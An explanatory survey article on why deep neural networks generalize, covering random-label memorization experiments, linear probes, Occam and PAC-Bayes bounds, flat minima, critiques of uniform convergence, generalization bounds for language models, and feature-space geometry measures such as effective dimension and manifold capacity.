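# Why neural networks generalize: the geometry of their features and the logic of their decisions

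## The puzzle of generalization and what would explain it

Generalization is a model's ability to give correct answers on data it has not seen before. Deep neural networks, the models behind today's image classifiers and chatbots, often generalize well, which is surprising because they have enough adjustable parameters to store their training data outright. The reason is still a central open question in learning theory, according to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026).

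A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A network that classifies animal photographs takes in a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each class (cat, dog, horse), and its answer is the class with the highest score. Engineers train the network on labeled pictures, the training data, with an algorithm that adjusts the weights a little at a time to lower the loss, a number that grows as the outputs depart from the correct labels. The usual algorithm is stochastic gradient descent, which works through the data in small batches. One full pass through the data is called an epoch. After training, engineers evaluate the network on test data, which are pictures from the same source not used in training.

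Suppose the trained network gets 10 of its 1,000 training pictures wrong, an error of 1%, and 60 of 500 test pictures, an error of 12%. The generalization gap is the difference, 11 percentage points. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, write it as L(f) − L̂(f), where L(f) is the error of network f over all data of the given kind and L̂(f) is its error on the training examples. Nobody can measure L(f) directly, so researchers use the test error to estimate it. A network with a small gap can still be inaccurate. If it gets 40% wrong on both sets, its gap is zero. But large networks usually reach a training error near zero, and the gap is then almost equal to the test error.

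A network with a large gap overfits, meaning it has learned accidental details of the training pictures that do not recur in others. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, place the start of overfitting at the point in training when the gap between test loss and training loss, until then close to zero, begins to grow. Memorization is the extreme case, in which a network works like a lookup table that is right about every stored picture and guesses on the rest. The term has no agreed formal definition, so Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, use a practical one and define memorization as whatever networks do when they train on noise.

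### Networks that fit random labels

Deep networks routinely perform well on new data even when they have more weights than training examples. The older expectation was that such models would fail on new data, because they have enough capacity (the range of functions a model can represent) to memorize every training example. One could still hope that something about the networks' design or training kept them from memorizing.

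Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested that hope with a simple experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, so a picture of a dog might be labeled "truck". They kept the networks and training settings the same. The networks still fitted the random labels, even though the labels had nothing to do with the images and learning them could not help classify other images.

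| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

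Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the networks in the last column had learned nothing that helped them classify new images. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, with over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any adjustment to its settings. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Evidently a network can learn the real pattern in some of its data while memorizing the rest.

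They also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can reproduce any labeling of n examples with d input values each. The construction projects the examples onto a line and gives each hidden unit a threshold just below one of them. The first example on the line then activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on, so the output weights can be solved for one by one. For CIFAR-10 as they prepared it (50,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels in three colors), the formula gives only 102,352 weights, and small Inception has sixteen times as many.

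Capacity cannot explain generalization, because small Inception had the same capacity when it scored 86% as when it scored 10%. In the same table, the three-layer perceptron has more weights than small Inception and also fits the true labels perfectly, yet it scores 33 points lower on test images. Regularizers, the standard tools against overfitting, do not explain it either. Adding two of them (a penalty on large weights, and training on randomly cropped copies of the images) raised small Inception's score by only about three points, to 89.05%.

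A network that can memorize its training data does not necessarily do so when the data are real. Arpit and colleagues trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different random starting points and checked which examples it got right. With real data, many examples came out right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, as expected if the easy ones fit some shared pattern. With random inputs, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) tested whether networks also agree on unseen images. They trained 20 networks from different starting weights on the true CIFAR-10 labels, and 20 more on one fixed set of random labels. The networks trained on true labels largely agreed with one another about new images. Those trained on random labels agreed on the training images, but on new images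 they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. It seems that networks can memorize a data set in many ways, but that training on real labels leads them to roughly the same function.

Some researchers think the puzzle is overstated. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) shows that a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, also fits noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still generalizes reasonably well. Wilson argues that flexibility does no harm as long as the model is biased toward simple solutions among those that fit, and that decades-old theory can describe this. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) lends some support by proving that even weights drawn at random from all those that fit the data will generalize, provided that a much smaller network could account for the same data. The objection counts against the claim that deep networks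 are unique. But Wilson's explanation also relies on a bias toward simplicity, so it agrees with Zhang and colleagues that capacity alone doesn't explain generalization. Researchers still have to find out what that bias amounts to in a particular trained network.

### Feature space and linear probes

Several proposed explanations concern what happens inside the network. A deep network computes in stages, called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using its weights, and passes on a new list. These numbers are called activations, and the full list for one input is its feature vector at that layer. In an image classifier, if a layer has 2,048 units, each picture becomes a point in a 2,048-dimensional space, called the layer's feature space. Pictures of cats form one cloud of points and pictures of dogs another. The classifier's last step is usually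 linear, so it can separate two clouds only if a flat boundary fits between them.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) measures how well a layer separates the classes by training a separate linear classifier, called a linear probe, on that layer's feature vectors. The probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the feature vector, W and b are the probe's weights, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training the probe doesn't change the network, and Alain and Bengio compare it to a thermometer. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probe's error on ImageNet fell almost continuously from 99% at the input to 51% after the thirteenth of the network's sixteen blocks of layers and 31% after the last.

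Later layers rearrange the information about the picture so that a flat boundary can separate the classes. They may lose some of this information along the way, but no layer can add any that the layer before it lacked.

Networks trained on shuffled labels still learn something about images. According to *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), probes on the hidden layers of such networks can recognize the true classes of new images better than the networks' own outputs do. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, found that the networks' weights line up with the main directions of variation in the images, which gives the networks a head start when they later train on a different task. These networks serve as a control only in the sense that the labels they learn to output follow no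 pattern that could carry over to new images.

### Familiar data and new kinds of data

So far, all the test images have been in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source as the training images. Out-of-distribution data can differ from the training data in several ways. One is to contain new classes. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and then tested their features on classes absent from the training data. Because a ten-class network has no output for an eleventh class, they tested whether a linear probe trained on the frozen features could tell the new classes apart. Corrupted images (blurred, noisy, too bright) keep the old classes and need no probe. A change of context is harder to notice in advance. For example, a network trained mostly on images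 of cows on grass may fail on a cow on a beach because it had been relying on the grass.

The distinction matters because accuracy on familiar data doesn't always predict performance on unfamiliar data. Chou and colleagues found that networks with similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 could differ drastically on new classes, but that ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor they tested for performance on corrupted images. An explanation of why networks succeed on familiar data may therefore explain little about why they succeed on new classes.

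### Four tests of an explanation

Many properties of a network correlate with its accuracy, so it helps to decide in advance what a good explanation must do.

The shuffled-label experiment provides a test for proposed measures of generalization. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, argue that a good measure cannot have the same value for a network trained on real labels and one trained on random labels. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, tried several measures of how far a network's internal features move during training, a common guess at what makes deep networks good. Most of these measures failed the test, with much the same values for true and shuffled labels. Jiang and colleagues warn that random labels make an artificial comparison,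 and a measure that passes the test may still be useless for ranking ordinary networks.

The more practical demand is prediction, which means computing the property without any test data and using it to tell which network will do better. Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 networks and compared the ranking by each of 40 measures with the ranking by generalization gap. Their score runs from 1 for identical rankings through 0 for unrelated ones to −1 for reversed ones. A weak predictor can still get a respectable score. A hypothetical measure that depended only on a network's depth would score 0.362 on their networks, but its score fell to 0.11 when they compared only networks that differed in a single setting and averaged over the settings. Weak predictors can go unnoticed in another way. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, showed that a tenfold change in one training setting,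 of a sort that barely affects test error, could reverse the trend of a popular measure based on the size of the weights.

A property that reliably predicts the generalization gap may still not cause it. For example, changing the batch size could shrink both the property and the gap, even if neither affects the other. The intervention test therefore involves changing the property itself. If the property is a cause, two conditions should hold: changing it should change the gap, and a change to the network that leaves its errors the same should leave the property roughly the same. One measure tested by Göring and colleagues failed the second condition. It separated true from shuffled labels on an artificial task, but when they scaled up the network's output by a factor of 100, the difference vanished while the error hardly changed. The first condition is hard to test cleanly. Researchers can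 add a penalty to the loss that pushes the property up or down, but Jiang and colleagues point out that the penalty may simply make training harder, and that the training algorithm already favors some solutions in ways that nobody can switch off.

The last test, the failure test, is whether an explanation predicts which cases will go wrong. In the example at the start, knowing that the error is 12% doesn't tell us which 60 pictures the network will miss. Test accuracy also won't reveal that the network relies on grass if the cows in the test pictures stand in fields too. An explanation could pass by predicting either which networks will do badly on a new kind of data or which individual inputs a network will get wrong. It has to do this before anyone has seen the failures, because it is easy to find a story that fits them afterwards.

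### Four kinds of explanation

Researchers have proposed four kinds of explanation. The oldest treats the network as a whole and holds that design and training favor simple or stable solutions among those that fit the data. It includes work on bounds on test error and on the flatness of the loss around the final weights. The second kind concerns feature geometry, meaning how the clouds of feature vectors spread, separate and shrink. A leading measure is effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud extends.

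Cheng and colleagues reject analysis in feature space. They rewrite the network's output as a sum of interactions, which are effects that depend on which parts of the input are present, and ask which of these recur on unseen data. They compare this to judging a person by the logic behind their behavior. Researchers who take the fourth view look for circuits, sets of components inside the network that together carry out an identifiable computation, and explain generalization by whether that computation also works on inputs outside the training set. Chou and colleagues, who favor geometry, doubt that predicting failure requires such detail. They point out that doctors made good use of blood pressure and cholesterol long before they understood the mechanisms behind them.

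## Explanations that treat the network as a whole

According to the oldest explanation of generalization, a network that fits its training data and is simple enough will probably do well on new data from the same source. The great strength of this explanation is that it can be proved. The proof uses only the trained network's training error and the length of its description, without referring to features or patterns.

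### A guarantee from a short description

Suppose that a file of K bits is enough to reconstruct a network f, in a file format fixed before anyone saw the data. If the n training examples are independent draws from one source, then with probability at least 1 − δ

L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Researchers call this an Occam bound, after Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler explanation. Wilson gives a short proof. For one network chosen in advance, the training error is an average of n independent trials. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, the training error understates the true error by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). But the training algorithm chooses the network using the data, so the guarantee must hold for all candidate networks at once. The proof therefore divides the permitted failure probability δ among the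 candidates and gives a network with a K-bit file the share δ · 2^(−K). These shares total at most δ if no file is the beginning of another. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ · 2^(−K) and solving for t gives the bound.

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with δ = 0.01 and K = 10,000, the fraction under the root is about 6,936 / 100,000, and the bound is 0.26. With at least 99% probability over the draw of training images, a network of that size with no training errors will get at most 26% of new images wrong. With K = 10 million the bound is 8.3, which researchers call vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1. The bound reaches 1 at about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. Small Inception, the 1.6-million-weight network from the random-label experiment, takes up about 53 million bits at the usual 32 bits per weight. Getting its bound below 1 would require compressing it to less than a tenth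 of a bit per weight.

The bound does give the right answer for random labels. Fifty thousand random labels in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information. A network that reproduces all of them can't have a description much shorter than that, so its bound is above 1. True labels follow a pattern, so a network that reproduces them can have a short description. Older measures such as the VC dimension (the largest number of examples that a type of network can label in every possible way) give the same value for true and random labels because they depend on everything the network could have learned.

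Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible file, but any file that works gives an upper limit on that length. So Wilson points out that one can train a network by any method, compress it, and put the size of the stored file into the formula.

### PAC-Bayes bounds and flat minima

A PAC-Bayes bound applies the same idea to a cloud of networks with slightly different weights. One chooses a probability distribution P over weights before training (the prior) and another, Q, after training. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) gives the bound in this form, where the averages run over networks drawn from Q:

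average L ≤ average L̂ + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ).

The term KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P and replaces the file length. Let P be random noise of spread σ around the starting weights w⁰, and Q the same noise around the trained weights w. Then KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w⁰‖² / (2σ²). Suppose training moved the weights a distance of 10. If the network still works with noise of σ = 0.1, the term is 5,000 and the penalty for 50,000 examples is 0.22. If it works only with noise up to σ = 0.01, the term is 500,000 and the penalty is 2.2, which is useless.

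We can picture the loss as a landscape over all possible weights, where training ends at a low point, or minimum. The minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. A network at a flat minimum tolerates noise in its weights, so they can be rounded coarsely without harm and the network needs fewer bits. The idea dates from 1997. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) recounts how it became central again in a debate about why networks trained in large batches generalize worse.

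A well-known weakness of flatness is that rescaling a network's weights can change it without changing the network's outputs. For example, the tiny network f(x) = b · max(0, ax) gives the same output for every x whether a = b = 1 or a = 100 and b = 0.01. Yet raising b by 0.01 changes the output by 1% in the first case and doubles it in the second, so the second network sits at a much sharper minimum. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) therefore uses relative flatness, which corrects for the scale of the weights. It cites experiments on grokking (a sudden rise in test accuracy long after the training data have been fitted) in which relative flatness consistently predicted the rise. Wilson accepts the rescaling problem but denies that the link between flatness and generalization is an accident, since flatter solutions are easier to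 compress and so have tighter generalization bounds.

### Soft preferences for simple solutions

These bounds give better guarantees for simpler networks, but they don't explain why training should find one. Wilson's explanation is a "soft inductive bias", which allows every solution but favors the simpler ones among those that fit the data. A hard bias would instead rule out complicated solutions, for example by allowing only straight lines.

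Wilson's main example is a polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on up to x¹⁵⁰, with a penalty on each coefficient that doubles with each power. If the data lie on a line, many settings of the coefficients fit them, but the straight line has the smallest penalty, so it is chosen. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial can still fit them with its high powers. Wilson also compared a quadratic, an ordinary degree-15 polynomial and a penalized degree-15 polynomial on three problems, with between 10 and 100 training points. The penalized polynomial did at least as well as the others throughout.

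This accounts for benign overfitting, in which a model fits even the noise in its training data and still predicts well. Wilson thinks it also explains double descent. As a model gets larger, its test error often falls, then rises as the model becomes just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again. The second fall puzzled many researchers because they expected a more flexible model to overfit more. Wilson traces the first reports of double descent to 1989, long before modern deep learning.

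Wilson's explanation starts from the point where the model can fit all the training data. Beyond it, many solutions have a training loss near zero, so the loss no longer distinguishes between them. Adding weights creates new solutions, and flat ones fill a growing share of the space, so training is more likely to reach one. To track this change, Wilson counts the directions in weight space that the data determine, using Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α), where λᵢ is the curvature of the loss in direction i and α is a constant. A sharply curved direction adds nearly 1 to the count and a flat one nearly 0. As he widened ResNet-18, an image network, the count rose up to the point of perfect fit and then fell along with the test error. A linear model behaved the same way. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) also attributes the effect to well-chosen inductive biases, and mentions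 later work in which the curve can have any number of peaks, depending on how the biases interact with the data.

Wilson doubts that stochastic gradient descent contributes much to the preference for simplicity, though many researchers credit it as the cause. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a set with low training loss, and these networks generalized about as well as ordinarily trained ones. If he is right, simple solutions are easy to find because they take up most of the volume in weight space, which agrees with what Madhow and Wang proved about randomly drawn weights.

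The polynomial shows that a soft bias is enough to produce these effects. But Wilson wrote that bias into the loss by hand, and nobody does that for a deep network. He reports that larger networks compress to smaller files after training than small networks do, and calls the reason an open question.

### The objection to uniform convergence

*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) challenges the method behind most generalization bounds. A uniform convergence bound limits the largest difference between true and training error over a whole set of candidate networks. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks, one image at a time, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but two well-known bounds based on the size of the weights rose by a factor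 of almost 5. These bounds clearly failed to capture something that affects generalization, though they behaved better with larger batches.

They then proved that the trouble can't always be repaired. In their example, each input has a few signal coordinates that reveal its class and a huge number of coordinates of random noise. After one training step, a linear classifier's weights contain the signal plus the sum of the noise from all the training examples. The classifier's score on an example is positive if its answer is right. A training example scores about 36, of which 4 comes from the signal and 32 from its own noise, which is part of the sum in the weights. A new example scores about 4, because its noise is unrelated to the noise in the weights. The classifier therefore generalizes almost perfectly.

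If we flip the sign of the noise in every training example, each one scores 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets them all wrong. The flipped data set is just as probable as the original, since the noise is symmetric, so a uniform convergence bound has to cover it. The true error is near 0 and the error on the flipped set is 100%, so the bound must be nearly 1. Discarding every classifier that training would never produce doesn't help, because the remaining ones all have this defect. Nagarajan and Kolter extended the result to PAC-Bayes bounds. They also found the same behavior in a real network trained to tell apart two spheres in 1,000 dimensions. They conjecture that deep networks learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities around the training points, where hardly any new inputs will fall.

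One solution is to bound the error of a cleaned-up version of the network. For example, deleting the stored noise from the linear classifier leaves a simple classifier with a good bound. In *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) use this idea to bound the learned network's error in terms of a substitute for which uniform convergence does work. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) objects that such repairs require either a substitute or a restricted problem. Nagarajan and Kolter had similarly objected that a good bound for the cleaned-up classifier doesn't fully explain why the original one generalizes.

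This complaint also applies to the best bounds for image networks. Wilson cites a 2022 bound by Sanae Lotfi and others, which guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a heavily compressed version of a network with millions of weights. Zhang and Louis analyzed this kind of bound and found that most of its value came from the compressed network's training error, which was large and grew with the amount of data. The complexity term hardly changed as they added data, on either CIFAR-10 or MNIST. Wilson replies to critics of compression that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals. That makes the guarantee worth having, but a complexity term that hardly changes with more data doesn't reflect what the network gains from the extra examples.

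### Comparing the measures

A bound can be far too high and still rank networks correctly, so researchers have also tested these quantities as predictors of generalization. In the large comparison by Jiang and colleagues, measures based on sharpness, including PAC-Bayes ones, predicted it best. Many measures based on the size of the weights ranked networks backwards, especially the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most that each layer can stretch its input).

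Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that averages over many settings had hidden the failures. A theory that works for changes in depth but fails for changes in width is a poor theory, however good its average. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, then tested how well 24 measures predicted which network in a pair would have the larger generalization gap, using more than 1.6 million pairs. They scored each measure by its worst setting, and every measure was wrong every time for at least one change of setting. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data. The effects of changing width and depth were hard to predict with any of them, although some PAC-Bayes measures predicted well in a large share of the settings.

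Zhang and Louis found a subtler failure in a well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure. It gave nearly the same values for MNIST, a set of clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, even though these data sets differ greatly in difficulty for neural networks. They had more success with a bound based on the probability that randomly chosen weights produce a function that fits the training data. This bound put the three data sets in the right order and came close to the actual errors. But to compute it, they had to replace the network with a Gaussian process, which doesn't learn features, so the bound can't reflect what training does to a real network.

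There may be no perfect measure of generalization. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that, for models with more capacity than their data require, no bound computed from only the training data and the trained model can be close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every source of data. A bound that also takes the algorithm into account still can't be tight for every source if the algorithm does well on some of them, so a useful bound has to assume something about the data.

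### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is the average number of bits it needs to encode the actual next token. A bound on this loss is vacuous if it is no lower than the loss from random guessing. Tokens in one document depend on one another, so early bounds counted whole documents as examples. This left so few examples that the bounds were vacuous except for models compressed to the point of writing ungrammatical text.

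In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted each token as a data point. They treated it as a fresh draw given the text before it, so a version of the Occam argument works without assuming that tokens are independent. At two bits per weight, the 70 billion weights of LLaMA2-70B take up 140 billion bits. With the 1.2 trillion tokens in their data, the square root in the Occam bound is 0.20. Even after this is multiplied by the range of the loss, the resulting bound is better than random guessing, and the model writes good text. They also found that a model lost memorized facts sooner than regular patterns as they compressed it, as one would expect if memorization takes more bits.

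Their guarantee covers only new tokens that follow passages already in the training text, which is a serious restriction. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens can follow a given passage, so the model can't rely on recall. Across GPT-2 models of several sizes, an estimate of the quantity they bound had a 97.9% correlation with average accuracy on other tasks. This supports using the quantity as an indicator, but it doesn't extend the theorem to new passages.

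Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, used the same setting to ask why larger models generalize better. They assumed one weight for every 20 training tokens, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute. For a typical model stored at three bits per weight, they estimated that the bound is about 1.8 nats per token above the training loss (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is around 2 nats per token, and random guessing would give a loss of 11. Some terms of the bound shrink as models grow, because the loss varies less from token to token and rounding the weights raises it less, but these terms make up only a small part of the 1.8 nats. The rest depends on the number of bits per weight, so the argument for a large improvement with scale relies on their claim that larger models store less information in each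 weight.

Later bounds cover more cases but are not always much tighter. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts active internal features instead of weights. Its bound for GPT-2 Small is 14.84 bits per token, compared with a measured loss of 7.37 and a loss of 15.62 for random guessing. With less calibration data, the bound rises to 20.11 and becomes vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) derives bounds for the choice of a prompt, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives them for training in which a program checks the model's answers.

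### Pointwise bounds

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, give each trained network its own measure of complexity. For a fully connected network, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound the generalization gap by

√( (1/n) Σ (d_in + d_out) · d_eff ),

where the sum runs over the layers, d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs of a layer, and d_eff is roughly the number of directions in which the feature vectors entering it spread out. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. If the features entering it use only ten directions, it adds 2,000 × 10 = 20,000 to the sum. With 50,000 examples, that layer alone would give 0.63, against 4.5 if one counted its weights. In their experiments the measure fell as networks grew, and in an image network trained on CIFAR-10 most layers had an effective rank near zero.

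Nagarajan and Kolter showed that their argument also covers bounds that give each network its own value, so that property alone doesn't exempt Li and Xu's bound. Li and Xu's bound improves by using the geometry of the features inside the network, and it can be small only because those features are compressed. In the linear example, the noise fills more directions than there are training examples, so the bound would be large there too. Li and Xu's general theorem also depends on the unknown source of the data. Computing the same quantity from the training examples alone requires an extra condition, and they leave open when it holds.

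### Which inputs go wrong

A guarantee of at most 16.6% error doesn't identify which pictures the network will misclassify, and it covers only pictures from the same distribution as the training data. A network that relies on grass to recognize cows may have a short description and a flat minimum and still misclassify a cow on a beach.

One account of the whole network does reach individual inputs. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, build on a formula that Pedro Domingos published in 2020 for networks trained by gradient descent in very small steps:

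f(x) = f₀(x) − (1/N) Σ ∫ K_t(x, x_n) · ℓ′_n(t) dt.

The network's answer for input x is its answer before training, f₀(x), plus a contribution from each of the N training examples. Each contribution depends on ℓ′_n(t), the rate at which the loss on example n would change with the network's output at time t, so an example contributes more while the network still gets it wrong. It also depends on K_t(x, x_n), which measures the similarity of the two inputs by whether the same changes to the weights would alter the outputs for both. Guo and colleagues extend the formula to training on random batches, which engineers use in practice. There it holds approximately and for the average output. They show that the error remaining after training comes mainly from parts of the task that this similarity doesn't capture.

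If the network calls the cow on the beach a camel, the formula could in principle identify the training pictures of camels that pushed it toward that answer. But K_t sums the effects of every weight into one number, so a high similarity between the cow and a camel could come from the sand, the animal's color or its outline, and the formula doesn't separate them.

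## Explanations from the geometry of feature space

Researchers who favor geometry explain generalization by how a network's layers separate class manifolds. A class manifold is the cloud of feature vectors that the examples of one class produce. At the input, these clouds are tangled. A photograph of a black cat on a sofa may have pixel values closer to those of a black dog on the same sofa than to those of a white cat in snow. Each layer moves the clouds further apart and makes them more compact, until flat boundaries can separate them with a wide margin. A new picture of a cat then produces a point in or near the cat cloud, on the correct side of the boundary.

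*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) treats learning as this untangling. *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization* (Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker, 2024) describes ordinary test accuracy in similar terms. Test pictures are new points from the same manifold as the training pictures, so a network should do well if it can interpolate between the points it was trained on. This account also fits memorization. To memorize random labels, a network has to put pictures that look alike in different clouds, and a new picture may fall into any of them.

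Testing the idea requires measuring how compact and separable the features are. Researchers use several measures, and the same features can be low-dimensional by one and high-dimensional by another.

### How many directions a cloud fills

The usual starting point is the covariance matrix of the feature vectors. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, ..., λ_d give the variance of the cloud along each of its main axes. The participation ratio, which many papers call the effective dimension, is

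(λ₁ + λ₂ + ... + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + ... + λ_d²).

For eigenvalues of 4, 4, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 10² / 34, or about 2.9. The cloud extends in four directions, but the two weak ones together count as only about one. Four equal eigenvalues would give 4, and a single nonzero one would give 1. Rotating the cloud or enlarging it evenly doesn't change the ratio.

The ratio depends heavily on which cloud one measures. Chou and colleagues compute it for each class and average the results, while other researchers pool the images of all classes. Suppose a network has shrunk each of ten classes to a single point and spaced the points equally. Each class cloud then has no extent, but the ten points together vary equally in nine directions, so the pooled ratio is 9, or K − 1 for K classes.

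Intrinsic dimension, by contrast, is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the cloud. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle locates each point, but a participation ratio of 2, because they vary equally in both directions of the plane. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (Dong, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) found cases of this, in which a network's features lay on a curved line inside a plane.

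To estimate intrinsic dimension, researchers often use the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. If the points are spread evenly over that short range, the ratio r₂/r₁ is at most μ with probability 1 − μ^(−d), where d is the intrinsic dimension. Half of the ratios should lie below 2^(1/d), which is 2 for a line, 1.41 for a surface and 1.04 for 18 dimensions, so the two distances become more alike as the dimension rises. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, obtained an estimate of about 18 for the last hidden layer of VGG-16, an image network. They also found that it took about 200 main axes to account for 90% of the variance in that layer, and concluded that the clouds of points are low-dimensional but strongly curved.

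Schulte and Rügamer (2026) proved in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that these estimates can't be tracking the true intrinsic dimension. In almost every network that researchers have measured, the estimate rises over the early layers and falls later. But nearly all standard layers are Lipschitz maps, meaning that they stretch distances by no more than some fixed factor. Such a map can lower the intrinsic dimension, for example by flattening a surface into a line, but can't raise it. The true dimension therefore can't rise over the early layers as the estimates do.

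In three language models, Schulte and Rügamer traced the early rise to a general expansion. The feature vectors moved away from one another, and the distances to near and far neighbors grew by similar amounts, so their ratios shrank toward 1. The estimates closely followed the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is high when variance is spread evenly over many directions. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives a simple example of how such an estimate can fail. If one coordinate of a cloud of points is stretched by a large factor, a finite sample looks like a line, and the estimate drops to 1. Nearest-neighbor estimates may therefore have more in common with the participation ratio than their name suggests, though the figures of 18 and 200 show that they aren't interchangeable with measures of variance.

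### Manifold capacity

None of these quantities depends on the labels of individual points, and a cloud may extend far in a direction that is irrelevant to every boundary. Manifold capacity measures separability directly. If we project the clouds of P classes onto N randomly chosen directions, a flat boundary will nearly always still separate the classes when N is large, but rarely when N is very small. The critical number N_crit is the smallest N for which separation succeeds at least half the time, and the capacity is P / N_crit. Well-separated clouds remain separable after projection onto few directions, so they have a low N_crit and a high capacity.

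Chou and colleagues break N_crit down into properties of the clouds:

N_crit = P · D / (U · (1 + 1/R²)).

Here D is the task-relevant dimension of the clouds and R is their radius, roughly their spread relative to the distance of their centers from the origin. U, the utility, lies between 0 and 1. With ten classes, D = 10, R = 1 and U = 0.9, the formula gives 100 / 1.8, or about 56 directions. Halving D to 5 halves N_crit to about 28 and doubles the capacity from 0.18 to 0.36. Halving the radius instead gives 100 / 4.5, or about 22. The radius matters much less for wide clouds, where halving it from 10 to 5 lowers N_crit by only 3%.

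The utility, U, corrects for compression that doesn't make the clouds easier to separate. Without it, N_crit would fall to zero as the clouds shrank to points, but separating even single points requires some directions. U therefore goes to zero as the radius does. Chou and colleagues define the three quantities so that the formula holds exactly for any set of clouds, which means no test can refute it. It is useful only for dividing up the reasons why one network's classes are easier to separate than another's.

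D and R depend on the task because they are calculated from anchor points. For a given random direction, the anchor point of a class is the point in its cloud (including mixtures of its examples) that matters most for separating the classes along that direction. The calculation uses many random directions, so points that are important for the boundary get more weight. A cat cloud might vary widely in sofa color, but this adds little to D if no boundary depends on it.

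### Margins and neural collapse

An older measure of separability is the margin, the distance from a feature vector to the nearest decision boundary. For a picture of class a with rival class b, the margin is the difference between the two scores divided by the length of w_a − w_b, where w_a and w_b are the weights that the last layer uses to compute those scores. If the scores are 7 and 3 and the length is 2, the margin is 2, and any smaller change to the features leaves a ahead of b. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten raises the scores to 70 and 30 without changing the margin. Enlarging all the features increases the margin, so it is informative only relative to the size of the clouds.

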